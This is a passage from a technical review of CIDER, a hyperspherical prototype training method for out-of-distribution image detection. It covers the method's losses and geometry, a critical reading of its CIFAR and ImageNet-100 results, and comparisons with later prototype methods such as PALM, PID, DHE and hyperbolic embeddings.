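Ming and colleagues set $\lambda_c$ to 2 so that the two terms have similar values at the start of training. Dispersion alone would not be enough, because the images of a class can scatter widely without changing their average direction. *Keep Your Distance*, a paper on spreading embeddings over a sphere, notes that dispersion usually has to be traded off against the main training objective. The conflict is smaller in CIDER because, with enough dimensions, both terms are minimised when every image lies exactly on its prototype and the prototypes are evenly spaced.

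### One training step

With CIFAR-10 and the default settings, one step of training goes as follows:

1. Draw 512 training images and make two randomly altered copies of each, 1,024 in total.
2. Pass each copy through the encoder and the projection head, and scale the resulting 128 numbers to length one to get its embedding *z*.
3. Use each embedding to update the prototype of its class.
4. Compute both losses with the updated prototypes.
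5. Adjust the weights of the encoder and the projection head by gradient descent.

The update in step 3 is a moving average:

$$\mu_c\leftarrow\frac{\alpha\mu_c+(1-\alpha)z}{\lVert\alpha\mu_c+(1-\alpha)z\rVert}$$

With the default $\alpha$ of 0.95, an embedding 20 degrees from its prototype turns the prototype about one degree towards itself. This update takes much less computation than recomputing each class mean from the whole training set, which would slow training considerably.

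On CIFAR-10, less than 1% of a prototype comes from earlier batches. The pseudocode of Ming and colleagues updates the average one copy at a time, and each class has about 102 copies in a batch, so the prototype's earlier value is multiplied by 0.95 to the power of 102, or about 0.005. On CIFAR-100, each class has only about ten copies in a batch, and a prototype keeps roughly 60% of its earlier value.

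Prototypes also reduce the number of comparisons. With 1,024 copies, SupCon compares every copy with every other, about 524,000 pairs. CIDER compares each copy with ten prototypes and the prototypes with one another, about 10,000 pairs.

### How the dispersion loss changes the encoder

The dispersion loss contains only prototypes, and gradient descent does not adjust those. It can still change the encoder because the prototypes are updated before the losses are computed, so each one contains embeddings from the current batch. If $\mu_c'$ is the prototype after an update with embedding *z*, then

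$$\frac{\partial\mu_c'}{\partial z}=\frac{1-\alpha}{r}\left(I-\mu_c'\mu_c'^{\top}\right),\qquad r=\lVert\alpha\mu_c+(1-\alpha)z\rVert$$

The factor $(1-\alpha)/r$ is about 0.05, so turning one embedding by one degree turns the prototype by up to a twentieth of a degree. The matrix in brackets removes any change along the prototype, which would affect only its length. Gradient descent on the dispersion loss turns the dog embeddings slightly away from the cat prototype, which turns the dog prototype the same way. If about 100 dog embeddings turned together by one degree, the prototype would turn by almost a full degree.

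A reimplementation of CIDER has to preserve this connection, because if the code treats the updated prototypes as constants, the dispersion loss has no gradient and no effect on training. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) use the same kind of moving average in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and also explain that their loss between prototypes mainly regularises the image embeddings.

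The value of $\alpha$ therefore also affects how strongly the dispersion loss acts. On CIFAR-100, about 40% of a prototype comes from the current batch when $\alpha$ is 0.95, and nearly all of it when $\alpha$ is 0.5. This may help explain why Ming and colleagues found that 0.5 worked better on that dataset. A drawback of the lower value is that half of each prototype comes from the last image of its class.

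### Scoring a new image

CIDER's default detection score is Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score, which does not use the prototypes. *k* is set to 100 for CIFAR-10 and 300 for CIFAR-100, though Ming and colleagues report similar performance for values from 10 to 500. As with SupCon, a separate linear classifier predicts the class label.

Ming and colleagues do not specify whether the score compares the encoder's features or the projection head's output. The difference matters because both losses act on the projected vectors, so the projection head could do some of the spreading and leave the encoder's features less well separated. Lu and colleagues train on projected vectors but measure distances between encoder features, as several earlier methods do. If CIDER does the same, angles between projected vectors are only indirect evidence of how well separated the features used for detection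 are. The angle between encoder features also has a lower maximum. In a standard ResNet, these features are averages of non-negative activations, so no two can be more than 90 degrees apart.

*T2FNorm* (2024) scales features to length one during training but computes the detection score from unscaled features, so that feature length can still affect it.

### The angles between ten classes

The 96.4-degree limit follows from adding up the prototypes. If *C* unit vectors all have the same cosine *c* with one another, the squared length of their sum is $C+C(C-1)c$. A squared length cannot be negative, so

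$$c\ge-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

For ten classes, the smallest possible cosine is −1/9, or 96.4 degrees. For 100 classes, the limit is 90.6 degrees. Reaching the limit requires at least $C-1$ dimensions. CIDER's 128 dimensions are enough for CIFAR-100 but not for the thousand classes of ImageNet, where some pairs must be less than 90 degrees apart.

Ming and colleagues measured the actual angles on CIFAR-10 test images. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures. They show how much farther an input exactly midway between two prototypes is from either one than a typical ID image is from its own prototype. All values are in degrees.

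| Training loss | Between two prototypes | ID image to its own prototype | Midpoint to either prototype | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 67.17 | 24.53 | 33.6 | 9.1 |
| SupCon | 75.50 | 22.08 | 37.8 | 15.7 |
| CIDER | 87.53 | 21.35 | 43.8 | 22.4 |

CIDER spaces classes farther apart than SupCon does, closing a little more than half of the difference between SupCon's spacing and the maximum. It widens the gap between ID images and the midpoint by 6.7 degrees, of which 6.0 come from dispersion and only 0.7 from tighter classes. The cross-entropy row is less comparable because a network trained with cross-entropy normally has no projection head. The angles in that row are probably between encoder features, and such angles cannot exceed 90 degrees.

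Ming and colleagues also measured the average angle from real OOD images to their nearest prototype and compared it with the same angle for ID images. Over five OOD sets, the OOD angle was larger by an average of 12.0 degrees with cross-entropy, 29.9 with SupCon and 42.5 with CIDER. Adding the ID angles from the table puts a typical OOD image about 52 degrees from its nearest prototype with SupCon and 64 degrees with CIDER. Both are well beyond the midpoint between two classes, so an image at the midpoint is a harder case than the average OOD image.

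CIFAR-100 images, the near-OOD set among the five, were closer, averaging about 46 degrees from the nearest prototype with SupCon and 53 with CIDER. A direction equally far from three evenly spaced prototypes would be 45 degrees from each with SupCon and 53 with CIDER, so these images may typically lie between several classes. The same averages could also arise if the images point in directions that have little to do with any class, since ten prototypes span at most ten of the 128 dimensions.

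### When OOD images do not fall between classes

The argument for dispersion depends on OOD inputs landing between the ID classes, so it doesn't apply to an image that lands inside one. For example, if a wolf activates the same features as a dog, its embedding may lie 20 degrees from the dog prototype, and moving the cat prototype away doesn't make the wolf easier to detect.

Wider spacing could make some OOD images harder to detect. CIDER isn't trained on foxes, so nothing in its loss keeps them midway between cats and dogs. To place cats and dogs almost at right angles, the encoder has to turn small visual differences into large changes of direction. A fox with a slightly doglike muzzle could then end up much closer to the dog class than it would with narrower spacing. The same amplification may place an unusual cat, which is ID, between the two classes, where the detector would flag it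 as OOD.

Average angles give little information about such cases. Ten classes form 45 pairs, so if cat and dog were only 50 degrees apart and the other 44 pairs were 90 degrees apart, the average would still be about 89 degrees. Averages over OOD images have a similar weakness, because FPR95 depends on the images closest to the ID data. On CIFAR-10, CIDER increased the average separation by 12.7 degrees over SupCon, yet its FPR95 was only 1.6 points lower than SSD+'s.

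Like some other methods, CIDER has the weakness of representing even a varied class by a single direction. Lu and colleagues argue that pulling every image of the class towards that direction can leave ID and OOD images mixed together.

### Cross-entropy, learned proxies and fixed prototypes

CIDER's compactness loss is closely related to ordinary cross-entropy. The last layer of a classifier has one weight vector per class, which one can think of as a prototype, and its logit is

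$$f_c(x)=w_c\cdot\phi(x)+b_c=\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\cos\theta_c+b_c$$

where $b_c$ is a constant for the class. Setting both lengths to one, dropping the constant and dividing by the temperature gives the logit in CIDER's compactness loss.

Fixing the lengths removes an easy way to lower the loss. Suppose an image's features have a cosine of 0.6 with the correct class's weights and 0.5 with the weights of the only other class, and the product of the lengths is 10 for both. The logits are 6 and 5, and the correct class gets a probability of 73%. Making the features five times as long raises the probability to 99% without changing the angles. CIDER would start from the same logits, but could raise the probability only by changing the angles.

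Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Neural Collapse by Design* that cross-entropy and supervised contrastive learning are two forms of one method that contrasts prototypes on a sphere. Both have the same theoretical optimum, called neural collapse, in which the embeddings of each class share a single direction and the classes are as far apart as possible, but neither reaches it in practice. On this view, SupCon's 75.5-degree separation between classes reflects incomplete optimisation rather than a loss that favours close classes. CIDER's dispersion term keeps pushing classes apart after the other losses have become small.

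Metric learning methods, which train networks to measure similarity, often use learned proxies. Like CIDER's prototypes, these represent classes, but gradient descent adjusts them directly. ProxyAnchor, the example that Ming and colleagues discuss, starts from random proxies and has no term that explicitly pushes them apart. Adding such a term would not necessarily spread out the image embeddings, because learned proxies can move while the embeddings stay where they are. CIDER's prototypes are moving averages of the embeddings, so they can move only if the embeddings do. When Ming and colleagues used gradient descent to learn CIDER's prototypes instead, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was about five points worse.

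Another option is to fix the prototypes at the maximum angle before training instead of learning them. This guarantees the best possible spacing with enough dimensions. But, as *Hyperspherical Classification with Dynamic Label to Prototype Assignment* (2024) points out, it treats all pairs of classes as equally similar, although a cat has more in common with a dog than with a truck. CIDER's dispersion loss favours the same even spacing, but its prototypes still follow the embeddings, so related classes can remain closer together if the encoder cannot fully separate them.

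## What did CIDER's own experiments show?

Ming and colleagues released their first results in 2022 and the final version in 2023. Zhang and colleagues later retested CIDER under a common protocol. The original experiments centre on CIFAR-100 and use ResNet-34, a mid-sized convolutional network, as the encoder. Ming and colleagues compared CIDER with eleven other methods, none of which used auxiliary outliers (real OOD images shown to the network during training).

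The OOD images came from five sets: house numbers (SVHN), textures, and three collections of scenes (Places365, LSUN and iSUN). SSD+, KNN+ and CIDER all trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training set). The table gives their results in per cent.

| OOD set | FPR95, SSD+ | FPR95, KNN+ | FPR95, CIDER | AUROC, SSD+ | AUROC, KNN+ | AUROC, CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 31.19 | 39.23 | 23.09 | 94.19 | 92.78 | 95.16 |
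| Places365 | 77.74 | 80.74 | 79.63 | 79.90 | 77.58 | 73.43 |
| LSUN | 79.39 | 48.99 | 16.16 | 85.18 | 89.30 | 96.33 |
| iSUN | 80.85 | 74.99 | 71.68 | 84.08 | 82.69 | 82.98 |
| Textures | 66.63 | 57.15 | 43.87 | 86.18 | 88.35 | 90.42 |
| Average | 67.16 | 60.22 | 46.89 | 85.90 | 86.14 | 87.67 |

CIDER's average FPR95 is 13.33 points lower than KNN+'s, but its AUROC is only 1.5 points higher. About half of the FPR95 gain comes from LSUN. Without LSUN, CIDER's lead over KNN+ shrinks to 8.5 points of FPR95 and 0.15 points of AUROC.

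On Places365, nine of the eleven other methods had a higher AUROC than CIDER, including the MSP baseline at 74.21%. CIDER and KNN+ both accept about four-fifths of these scenes as ID at the FPR95 threshold, so CIDER's lower AUROC means that it ranks more of the scenes above typical ID images. Some of the scenes are arguably ID, since CIFAR-100 and Places365 both have classes for forests, mountains, bridges and skyscrapers. But that overlap affects every method and doesn't explain why CIDER did worse than MSP.

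Subject matter alone can't explain the difference between LSUN and Places365 either, because both consist of scenes. How researchers crop or shrink photographs to CIFAR's 32 by 32 pixels may also matter.

### What the dispersion loss adds

Ming and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-100 with only one of the two losses to see what each contributes. The table shows AUROC for each OOD set and accuracy on the ID classes, both as percentages.

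| Loss | Places365 | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | SVHN | Average | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness only | 79.63 | 85.75 | 84.45 | 87.21 | 91.33 | 85.67 | 75.19 |
| Dispersion only | 54.76 | 69.81 | 54.99 | 44.26 | 46.48 | 54.06 | 2.03 |
| Both | 73.43 | 96.33 | 82.98 | 90.42 | 95.16 | 87.67 | 75.35 |

The network learns almost nothing when trained with dispersion alone. Adding dispersion to compactness raises the average AUROC by two points. All of that increase comes from LSUN, where AUROC rises by 10.6 points. The average over the other four datasets drops slightly, from 85.7% to 85.5%, with falls of 6.2 points on Places365 and 1.5 on iSUN.

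On this evidence, dispersion is key to detecting LSUN images but helps less with house numbers and textures. Ming and colleagues make the broader claim that it is key to strong OOD detection. The ablation reports only AUROC, and dispersion may have improved FPR95 more.

In an earlier version of the study, adding dispersion had a more even effect. It raised AUROC on all five sets and increased the average from 83.56% to 88.14%, although the gains were small on Places365 (78.81% to 79.08%) and only 3.5 points on LSUN. That version used the Mahalanobis score and a prototype update factor $\alpha$ of 0.95, whereas the final version uses nearest neighbours and an $\alpha$ of 0.5 on CIFAR-100. With the new settings, CIDER's average AUROC barely changed, but its AUROC rose by nine points on LSUN and fell by nearly six on Places365. The lower $\alpha$ may have caused these changes, since it makes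 the dispersion loss act more strongly on the encoder.

### Better training or a better score?

SSD+ and CIDER differ in both their training loss and their detection score, so comparing them directly mixes two effects. Ming and colleagues separated these effects by applying both scores to both networks. These are the average FPR95 values on CIFAR-100.

| Training loss | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
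|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 67.16 (SSD+) | 60.22 (KNN+) |
| CIDER | 44.39 | 46.89 |

CIDER's training lowers average FPR95 by 22.8 points with Mahalanobis distance and by 13.3 points with nearest neighbours. Both gains depend on LSUN, but the Mahalanobis gain depends on it more. With that score, FPR95 on LSUN falls from 79.4% to 11.1%, which accounts for 60% of the average improvement.

Which score works better depends on the training. After SupCon, nearest neighbours is better by 6.9 points, with nearly all of the difference coming from LSUN. After CIDER, Mahalanobis is better by 2.5 points, so the best result in the study does not come from CIDER's default score. Mahalanobis assumes Gaussian classes, which does no visible harm after CIDER training, although Ming and colleagues present avoiding that assumption as an advantage of nearest neighbours.

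### CIFAR-10 and the cross-entropy baselines

On CIFAR-10, with the smaller ResNet-18, CIDER's lead almost disappears. *Towards Reliable Foundation Models in the Open World* (Ming, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the CIDER study, reports an average FPR95 of 12.95% for CIDER, 13.66% for KNN+ and 14.56% for SSD+. SSD+ has the highest AUROC, at 97.38%, compared with 97.26% for CIDER and 97.22% for KNN+. CIDER's FPR95 had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across three runs, larger than its lead over KNN+.

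SupCon accounted for most of the reduction in FPR95 relative to cross-entropy training. With Sun and colleagues' nearest-neighbour score, FPR95 was 29.2% after cross-entropy training and 13.7% after SupCon training. CIDER's figure was less than one point lower than SupCon's.

Between the two versions of the study, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 changed far more for the cross-entropy baselines than for CIDER, as the table shows. The energy score in the second row is a post-hoc score equal to the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.

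| Method | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 69.67 | 57.67 |
| Energy | 67.50 | 38.02 |
| Mahalanobis | 57.15 | 37.94 |
| SSD+ | 14.56 | 14.56 |
| CIDER | 11.12 | 12.95 |

For the final version, Ming and colleagues replaced their own cross-entropy network with the one Sun and colleagues had published. The new network was more accurate (94.21% compared with 92.82%), and the energy score's FPR95 fell by almost 30 points. CIDER's advantage over the Mahalanobis baseline shrank from 46 points to 25, so much of the original gap had come from a weak baseline.

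The CIFAR-100 comparison has a similar problem, because the cross-entropy networks trained for 200 epochs and the contrastive ones for 500. Contrastive training also uses two altered copies of every image in each epoch, so CIDER's encoder processed about five times as many images if the baselines used one copy, as is usual. MSP's FPR95 of 83.1% may therefore overstate how far cross-entropy falls behind. The comparisons with SSD+ and KNN+ do not have this problem.

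The losses probably still account for a good part of the gap. In the earlier version, Ming and colleagues trained one CIFAR-100 network with cross-entropy and both CIDER losses. Average AUROC rose from 75.3% with cross-entropy alone to 86.3%, with almost the same accuracy. CIDER by itself reached 88.1%.

The choice of loss barely affects accuracy on the ID classes. In the thesis, accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 75.35% with CIDER, 75.11% with SupCon and 74.59% with cross-entropy.

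### More separation, but not always better detection

On CIFAR-10, CIDER separated ID from OOD images by an average of 42% more than SupCon did. Separability here is how much larger the angle to the nearest prototype is for OOD images than for ID images. The table gives separability on four OOD sets, along with the FPR95 of SSD+ and CIDER. According to Ming, both methods used the Mahalanobis score.

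| OOD set | Separability, SupCon | Separability, CIDER | FPR95, SSD+ | FPR95, CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | 28.55° | 48.37° | 10.56 | 5.45 |
| iSUN | 25.70° | 41.54° | 28.44 | 20.21 |
| SVHN | 37.70° | 51.65° | 2.47 | 2.89 |
| Textures | 33.45° | 39.60° | 9.27 | 12.33 |

The average angle grew on every set, but FPR95 improved on only two. The house-number images were already so far from the ID classes that there were almost no errors left to fix when the angle grew by another 14 degrees. For textures, the average angle grew by six degrees but more images were misclassified as ID, so the images closest to the ID data cannot have moved away as the average did. The prototype angle is also only a proxy for the Mahalanobis score, which accounts for how widely the features spread in each direction. A larger separability figure is therefore weak evidence of better detection unless the error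 rates improve too.

### The missing near-OOD test

Ming and colleagues motivate dispersion with a near-OOD example, a fox that falls between cats and dogs, but their main CIFAR-100 comparison has no near-OOD set. The earlier version tested near-OOD detection by using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as OOD data for each other, with the Mahalanobis score for every method. These are the AUROC values.

| Training | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 |
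|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.05 | 62.83 |
| SSD+ | 91.68 | 75.67 |
| CIDER | 93.04 | 77.02 |

The gain over SSD+ is about 1.4 points in both directions. This is consistent with the fox argument, but much smaller than a reader might expect from the headline result. The results don't include repeated runs, so part of the gain could be due to chance.

CIDER's 14-point lead over cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 is less impressive than it looks, because the plain Mahalanobis score is a poor choice for near-OOD data on a network trained with cross-entropy. Ren and colleagues' results for the same pair of datasets imply an AUROC of at least 78.5% for MSP on an ordinary classifier, which is above CIDER's 77.0%, although they used a different network. The version of the study in Ming's thesis does not include the near-OOD comparison.

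### Fine-tuning on ImageNet-100

CIFAR images are tiny, so Ming and colleagues added a test with larger photographs. They fine-tuned a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes for ten epochs, once with SupCon and once with CIDER. Fine-tuning updated only the last block of the encoder and the projection head. The OOD sets were scenes from SUN and Places365, textures, and plants and animals from iNaturalist, and none of their categories overlapped with the ID classes.

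CIDER beat SupCon on all four sets with the nearest-neighbour score. Both losses gave an AUROC between 95% and 100% and an FPR95 below 8%, so any difference between them had to be small.

Pretraining may explain why the task was so easy. An encoder pretrained on all of ImageNet can already recognise many things outside the 100 chosen classes, and most of the encoder stayed frozen. The experiment shows that CIDER can adapt an existing network, but it did not test training from scratch on a thousand classes.

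### Tuning and repeated runs

CIDER's main result on CIFAR-100 uses an $\alpha$ of 0.5. Ming and colleagues tried several values and found that 0.5 gave the lowest FPR95 averaged over the five OOD test sets, 46.89%. The same figure appears in the main comparison, so they chose the setting partly using the test data. On CIFAR-10, values of 0.95 to 0.99 worked better, so no single default suited both datasets.

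The earlier version shows how much the choice of $\alpha$ can matter. With $\alpha$ at 0.95, FPR95 was at least 50.75% for every compactness-loss weight tried. Changing only $\alpha$ to 0.5 lowered it to 44.65%. Those experiments used the Mahalanobis score, so the improvement of at least six points does not carry over exactly, but it is large compared with CIDER's 13.33-point lead over KNN+ on CIFAR-100. Without that advantage, CIDER would probably still have beaten KNN+, but by a smaller margin.

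A lucky run is a less likely explanation. Three runs with different random seeds gave an average FPR95 of 46.45% on CIFAR-100, with a standard deviation of 2.01 points. The gap to KNN+ is more than six times that standard deviation. The AUROC result is less secure because the three runs averaged 87.60%, only about 1.5 points above the single figure for KNN+, with a standard deviation of 1.03 points. Ming and colleagues give no spread for KNN+.

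Across repeated runs, results on individual test sets varied much more than the average. FPR95 on iSUN was 62.16% with a standard deviation of 8.48, compared with 71.68% in the main table. On LSUN, which accounts for much of CIDER's lead, it was 22.04% with a standard deviation of 5.12, compared with 16.16%. CIDER still has an advantage on LSUN in the repeated runs, but the main table's figure is at the favourable end of the results.

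CIDER mostly stayed ahead of SupCon when other parts of the set-up changed. It had a higher AUROC at batch sizes of 256, 512 and 1,024, and a lower FPR95 on several OOD sets with the larger ResNet-50. It worked best with a low temperature and a high learning rate. In the earlier version, with the Mahalanobis score and DenseNet-101, CIDER reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 10.0%, from 22.2% with SSD+, a much larger improvement than with ResNet-18. All the DenseNet runs used a batch size of only 128, which may have put SupCon at a disadvantage because it learns by comparing the images within a batch.

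### Why the headline gain has two values

Ming and colleagues report CIDER's lead over "the latest rival" as 13.33% in the final abstract and 19.36% in another version. Both figures are differences in FPR95, measured in percentage points. The 13.33-point difference is between KNN+ at 60.22% and CIDER at 46.89%, which means CIDER produces about 22% fewer false positives than KNN+.

The larger figure, 19.36, most likely refers to CIDER's lead over SSD+. The CIFAR-10 and near-OOD comparisons in the earlier version do not include KNN+, and SSD+ is the strongest competitor in both. In the final CIFAR-100 results, CIDER leads SSD+ by 20.27 points, and the small difference from 19.36 is consistent with the changes in settings between versions.

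The strongest rival on FPR95 was a method that combines cross-entropy with SimCLR, a contrastive loss that needs no labels. It reached 59.62%, slightly better than KNN+, the latest rival, but 12.73 points worse than CIDER.

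## Have later prototype methods improved on CIDER?

All the successors discussed here have better reported average results than CIDER when trained on CIFAR-100, and one has a reported FPR95 almost half as high. But most of these figures come from the developers' own experiments, and the gains shrink or disappear on near-OOD data. Some methods change the number of prototypes per class, while others change how the prototypes' positions are determined or the kind of space they lie in.

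### Several prototypes per class

Lu and colleagues replace CIDER's single prototype per class with *K* prototypes, six in the usual setting, so an image only has to lie near the ones that suit it. In their method, PALM, the compactness loss becomes

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_k w_{ik}^{c(i)}\exp(z_i\cdot p_k^{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_c\sum_k w_{ik}^{c}\exp(z_i\cdot p_k^{c}/\tau)}$$

Here $p_k^c$ is prototype *k* of class *c*, and $w_{ik}^c$ measures how strongly image *i* belongs to that prototype. With one prototype per class and all weights equal to one, this is CIDER's compactness loss. PALM recomputes the weights for each batch from the similarities between a class's images and its prototypes, and balances them so that the images don't all go to one prototype. It replaces CIDER's dispersion loss with a contrastive loss that pushes prototypes of different classes apart and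 pulls those of the same class together.

Six prototypes may be too many for apples and too few for a more varied class. Two 2026 papers with several authors in common therefore let the number vary. In Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the method is called APEX and sets the number before training. It fits mixtures of Gaussians with different numbers of clusters to each class and keeps the number with the lowest value of

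$$\text{BIC}=m\ln n-2\ln\hat L$$

where *m* is the number of parameters in the mixture, *n* is the number of images in the class and $\hat L$ is the likelihood of the data. An extra cluster always fits the data at least as well, but it has to improve the fit enough to pay for its parameters. The features for this step come from DINOv2, a large pretrained network, so APEX uses information that CIDER and PALM do not have. Its detection score is a Mahalanobis distance, reduced for classes whose prototypes lie close to their own images and far from other classes.

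*How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PID, which changes the number of prototypes during training. For 50 epochs, PID splits any prototype whose images have more than twice the average variance for that class. For the next 50, it deletes any prototype whose nearest neighbour from another class is less than 2.5 times as far away as its nearest neighbour from the same class. For example, if those cosine distances are 0.8 and 0.4, the ratio is 2 and PID deletes the prototype. On CIFAR-100, the total rose to 726 and then fell to 168, which is fewer than two per class and much closer to CIDER's 100 prototypes than to PALM's 600.

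Both papers use the same figures for the older methods. The table gives averages in per cent for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100. The far-OOD columns cover the five datasets from CIDER's experiments, and the near-OOD columns cover CIFAR-10 and three datasets of scaled-down photographs.

| Method | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN+ | 60.22 | 86.14 | 78.27 | 79.04 |
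| CIDER | 46.97 | 87.21 | 77.88 | 77.19 |
| PALM | 33.41 | 92.47 | 66.48 | 79.79 |
| APEX | 29.32 | 92.91 | 63.33 | 81.01 |
| PID | 25.27 | 93.93 | 63.59 | 80.01 |

PALM has a lower FPR95 than CIDER on four of the five far-OOD sets and about the same on textures, and its average AUROC is five points higher. CIDER's lead over KNN+ was much less evenly spread across the sets, with about half of it coming from LSUN.

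The gains over PALM are less certain. Lu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 93.82% for PALM on CIFAR-100, while the two 2026 papers list 92.47% for it. If the test sets are the same, APEX scores below PALM's original result and PID scores only 0.1 points above it.

PID's result in the table also depends on its splitting threshold, which was set to 2.0 times the average variance. Peng and colleagues tried five other values between 1.7 and 2.2, and FPR95 ranged from 33.4% to 42.2%, so none beat PALM. Moving the threshold by 0.1 in either direction raised FPR95 by at least 11 points, although the standard deviation across repeated runs was only 1.4. They list this sensitivity as a limitation. An engineer without access to the test sets would have little chance of finding the right value.

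APEX is steadier, but its explanation is less well supported than its results. With adaptive prototype counts alone and an ordinary Mahalanobis score, FPR95 was 30.1%. When Peng and colleagues shuffled the counts among classes, it rose only to 30.8%. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.3 points, so matching the number of prototypes to the class may hardly matter.

They also found that 9% of PALM's prototypes nearly coincided with a prototype of another class, such as leopard with tiger or rose with tulip. They count such a pair as a collision when its cosine distance is below 0.01, an angle of about 8 degrees. APEX had no collisions, but its closest pair has a distance of 0.013, or about 9 degrees, so some of its classes still have prototypes that are very close together.

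APEX's adjusted score lowered CIDER's FPR95 by 3.6 points without retraining. But it also replaced CIDER's nearest-neighbour distance with a Mahalanobis distance, and in Ming and colleagues' experiments that switch alone lowered FPR95 by 2.5 points.

Much of the near-OOD improvement comes from one dataset, ImageNet-RESIZE, where FPR95 fell from 56.9% with CIDER to 28.7% with PALM and 19.3% with PID. PID's FPR95 was 68.9% on ImageNet-FIX, which also contains shrunken ImageNet photographs but avoids the artefacts of careless resizing, so PID may partly be detecting those artefacts. Without ImageNet-RESIZE, average near-OOD AUROC is 77.1% for KNN+, 75.4% for PALM, 74.7% for PID and 73.7% for CIDER. On CIFAR-10, PID's AUROC was only 67.7%, compared with 73.3% for CIDER and 76.3% for the MSP baseline.

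### Prototypes fixed at the maximum distance

CIDER's dispersion loss pushes the classes towards even spacing but does not get them all the way. Zou, Wan and colleagues, in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, place the prototypes before training starts. Their method, DHE, begins with class averages and moves them by gradient descent on

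$$L_{\text{as}}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\left(\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\left(\frac{\left(\mu_i\cdot\mu_j+\frac{1}{C-1}\right)^2}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

The squared term is zero when two prototypes have a cosine similarity of −1/(*C* − 1), the value for even spacing, so the loss reaches its minimum of zero only when every pair has this similarity. The prototypes then stay fixed while the network trains with CIDER's compactness loss alone.

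Zou and colleagues support this design with two theorems. According to one, the false positive rate is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between them. This can hold only under an assumption about where OOD images land, because wider spacing between classes does not help detect images that land inside one.

The other theorem concerns the sum of squared distances between prototypes. It gives an upper limit of *C*² and states that only even spacing reaches it. The limit is correct, but the claim about even spacing is not. For unit vectors, expanding the squares gives

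$$\sum_{i<j}\lVert\mu_i-\mu_j\rVert^2=C^2-\Bigl\lVert\sum_i\mu_i\Bigr\rVert^2$$

The sum is therefore largest whenever the prototypes add up to zero. Ten prototypes would achieve this with five at one point on the sphere and five at the opposite point, but five classes would then share each position. So a large average distance doesn't guarantee that every pair of classes is well separated. The method avoids this problem because its loss sets a target for each pair.

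On CIFAR-100, with CIDER's network and training settings, DHE had an average FPR95 of 43.52%, 5.37 points lower than CIDER's 48.89%. AUROC rose by only 0.4 points, from 87.39% to 87.82%. With the Mahalanobis score, DHE improved FPR95 by 4.8 points and AUROC by one point. CIDER's FPR95 in this comparison is two points worse than the 46.89% that Ming and colleagues published. Against their figure, DHE's improvement would be 3.4 points, and chance could account for part of that, since CIDER's FPR95 varied between runs with a standard deviation of two points.

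DHE also trains faster than CIDER. An epoch took 50 seconds with DHE, about the same as with SupCon, and 131 seconds with CIDER. Over 500 epochs, that is about 7 hours instead of 18. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to CIDER's moving average. If their CIDER code updates the prototypes one image at a time, as in Ming and colleagues' pseudocode, updating them with the whole batch at once might remove much of the gap.

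### Prototypes arranged as a tree

Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes (2025), in *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, give up even spacing and keep related classes closer together. They place the prototypes in hyperbolic space, which they represent as a ball of radius one with the distance

$$d(x,y)=\cosh^{-1}\left(1+\frac{2\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{(1-\lVert x\rVert^2)(1-\lVert y\rVert^2)}\right)$$

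Distances grow towards the edge of the ball. An outward step of 0.1 in radius covers a distance of 0.20 from the centre, but 1.15 from a radius of 0.85. The extra room near the edge suits a tree, which has more branches at each deeper level.

CIFAR-100 groups its classes into superclasses, which form a tree. Leopard and tiger are both large carnivores, so the path between them has two steps, while the path from leopard to bus has four. Kasarla and colleagues move the prototypes until the hyperbolic distances between them match these step counts as closely as possible, and add a loss that keeps classes on the same level equally far from the centre. They then fix the prototypes and train the network with cross-entropy, using the negative distance to each prototype as that class's logit. They expect OOD images to land between the classes or near the centre, where no class is much closer than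 the others.

They compared their method with CIDER and PALM on OpenOOD's test sets for CIFAR-100, using the nearest-neighbour score for all three. The table gives AUROC, because OpenOOD's FPR95 follows the other convention.

| Method | Far-OOD | Near-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIDER | 86.18 | 75.43 |
| PALM | 87.76 | 78.96 |
| Hyperbolic prototypes | 89.45 | 78.50 |

The hyperbolic network had an advantage over the others because it learned from a hierarchy showing which classes are related. To separate the effect of the space from that of the hierarchy, Kasarla and colleagues also tested hyperbolic prototypes without a hierarchy. These improved AUROC over an ordinary classifier for three of five detection scores, and adding the hierarchy improved the results further. That experiment did not test a hierarchy in ordinary space, so the hierarchy may account for more of the gain than the hyperbolic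 space does.

On near-OOD data, an ordinary cross-entropy network with the nearest-neighbour score reached 78.45%, three points above CIDER and about level with the other two prototype methods. The same network reached 79.08% with GEN, a score based on the entropy of the softmax probabilities, and this was higher than any of the prototype methods. These experiments therefore give no reason to prefer prototype training for near-OOD detection on CIFAR-100.

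The hierarchy seems to help more in other near-OOD tests. When a network was trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and the other half served as OOD data, AUROC rose from 77.8% with ordinary training to 82.6% with the hierarchy. On ImageNet-100, which has a six-level hierarchy, near-OOD AUROC with nearest neighbours rose from 81.1% to 87.9%. Neither test included CIDER or PALM.

### How far the comparisons can be trusted

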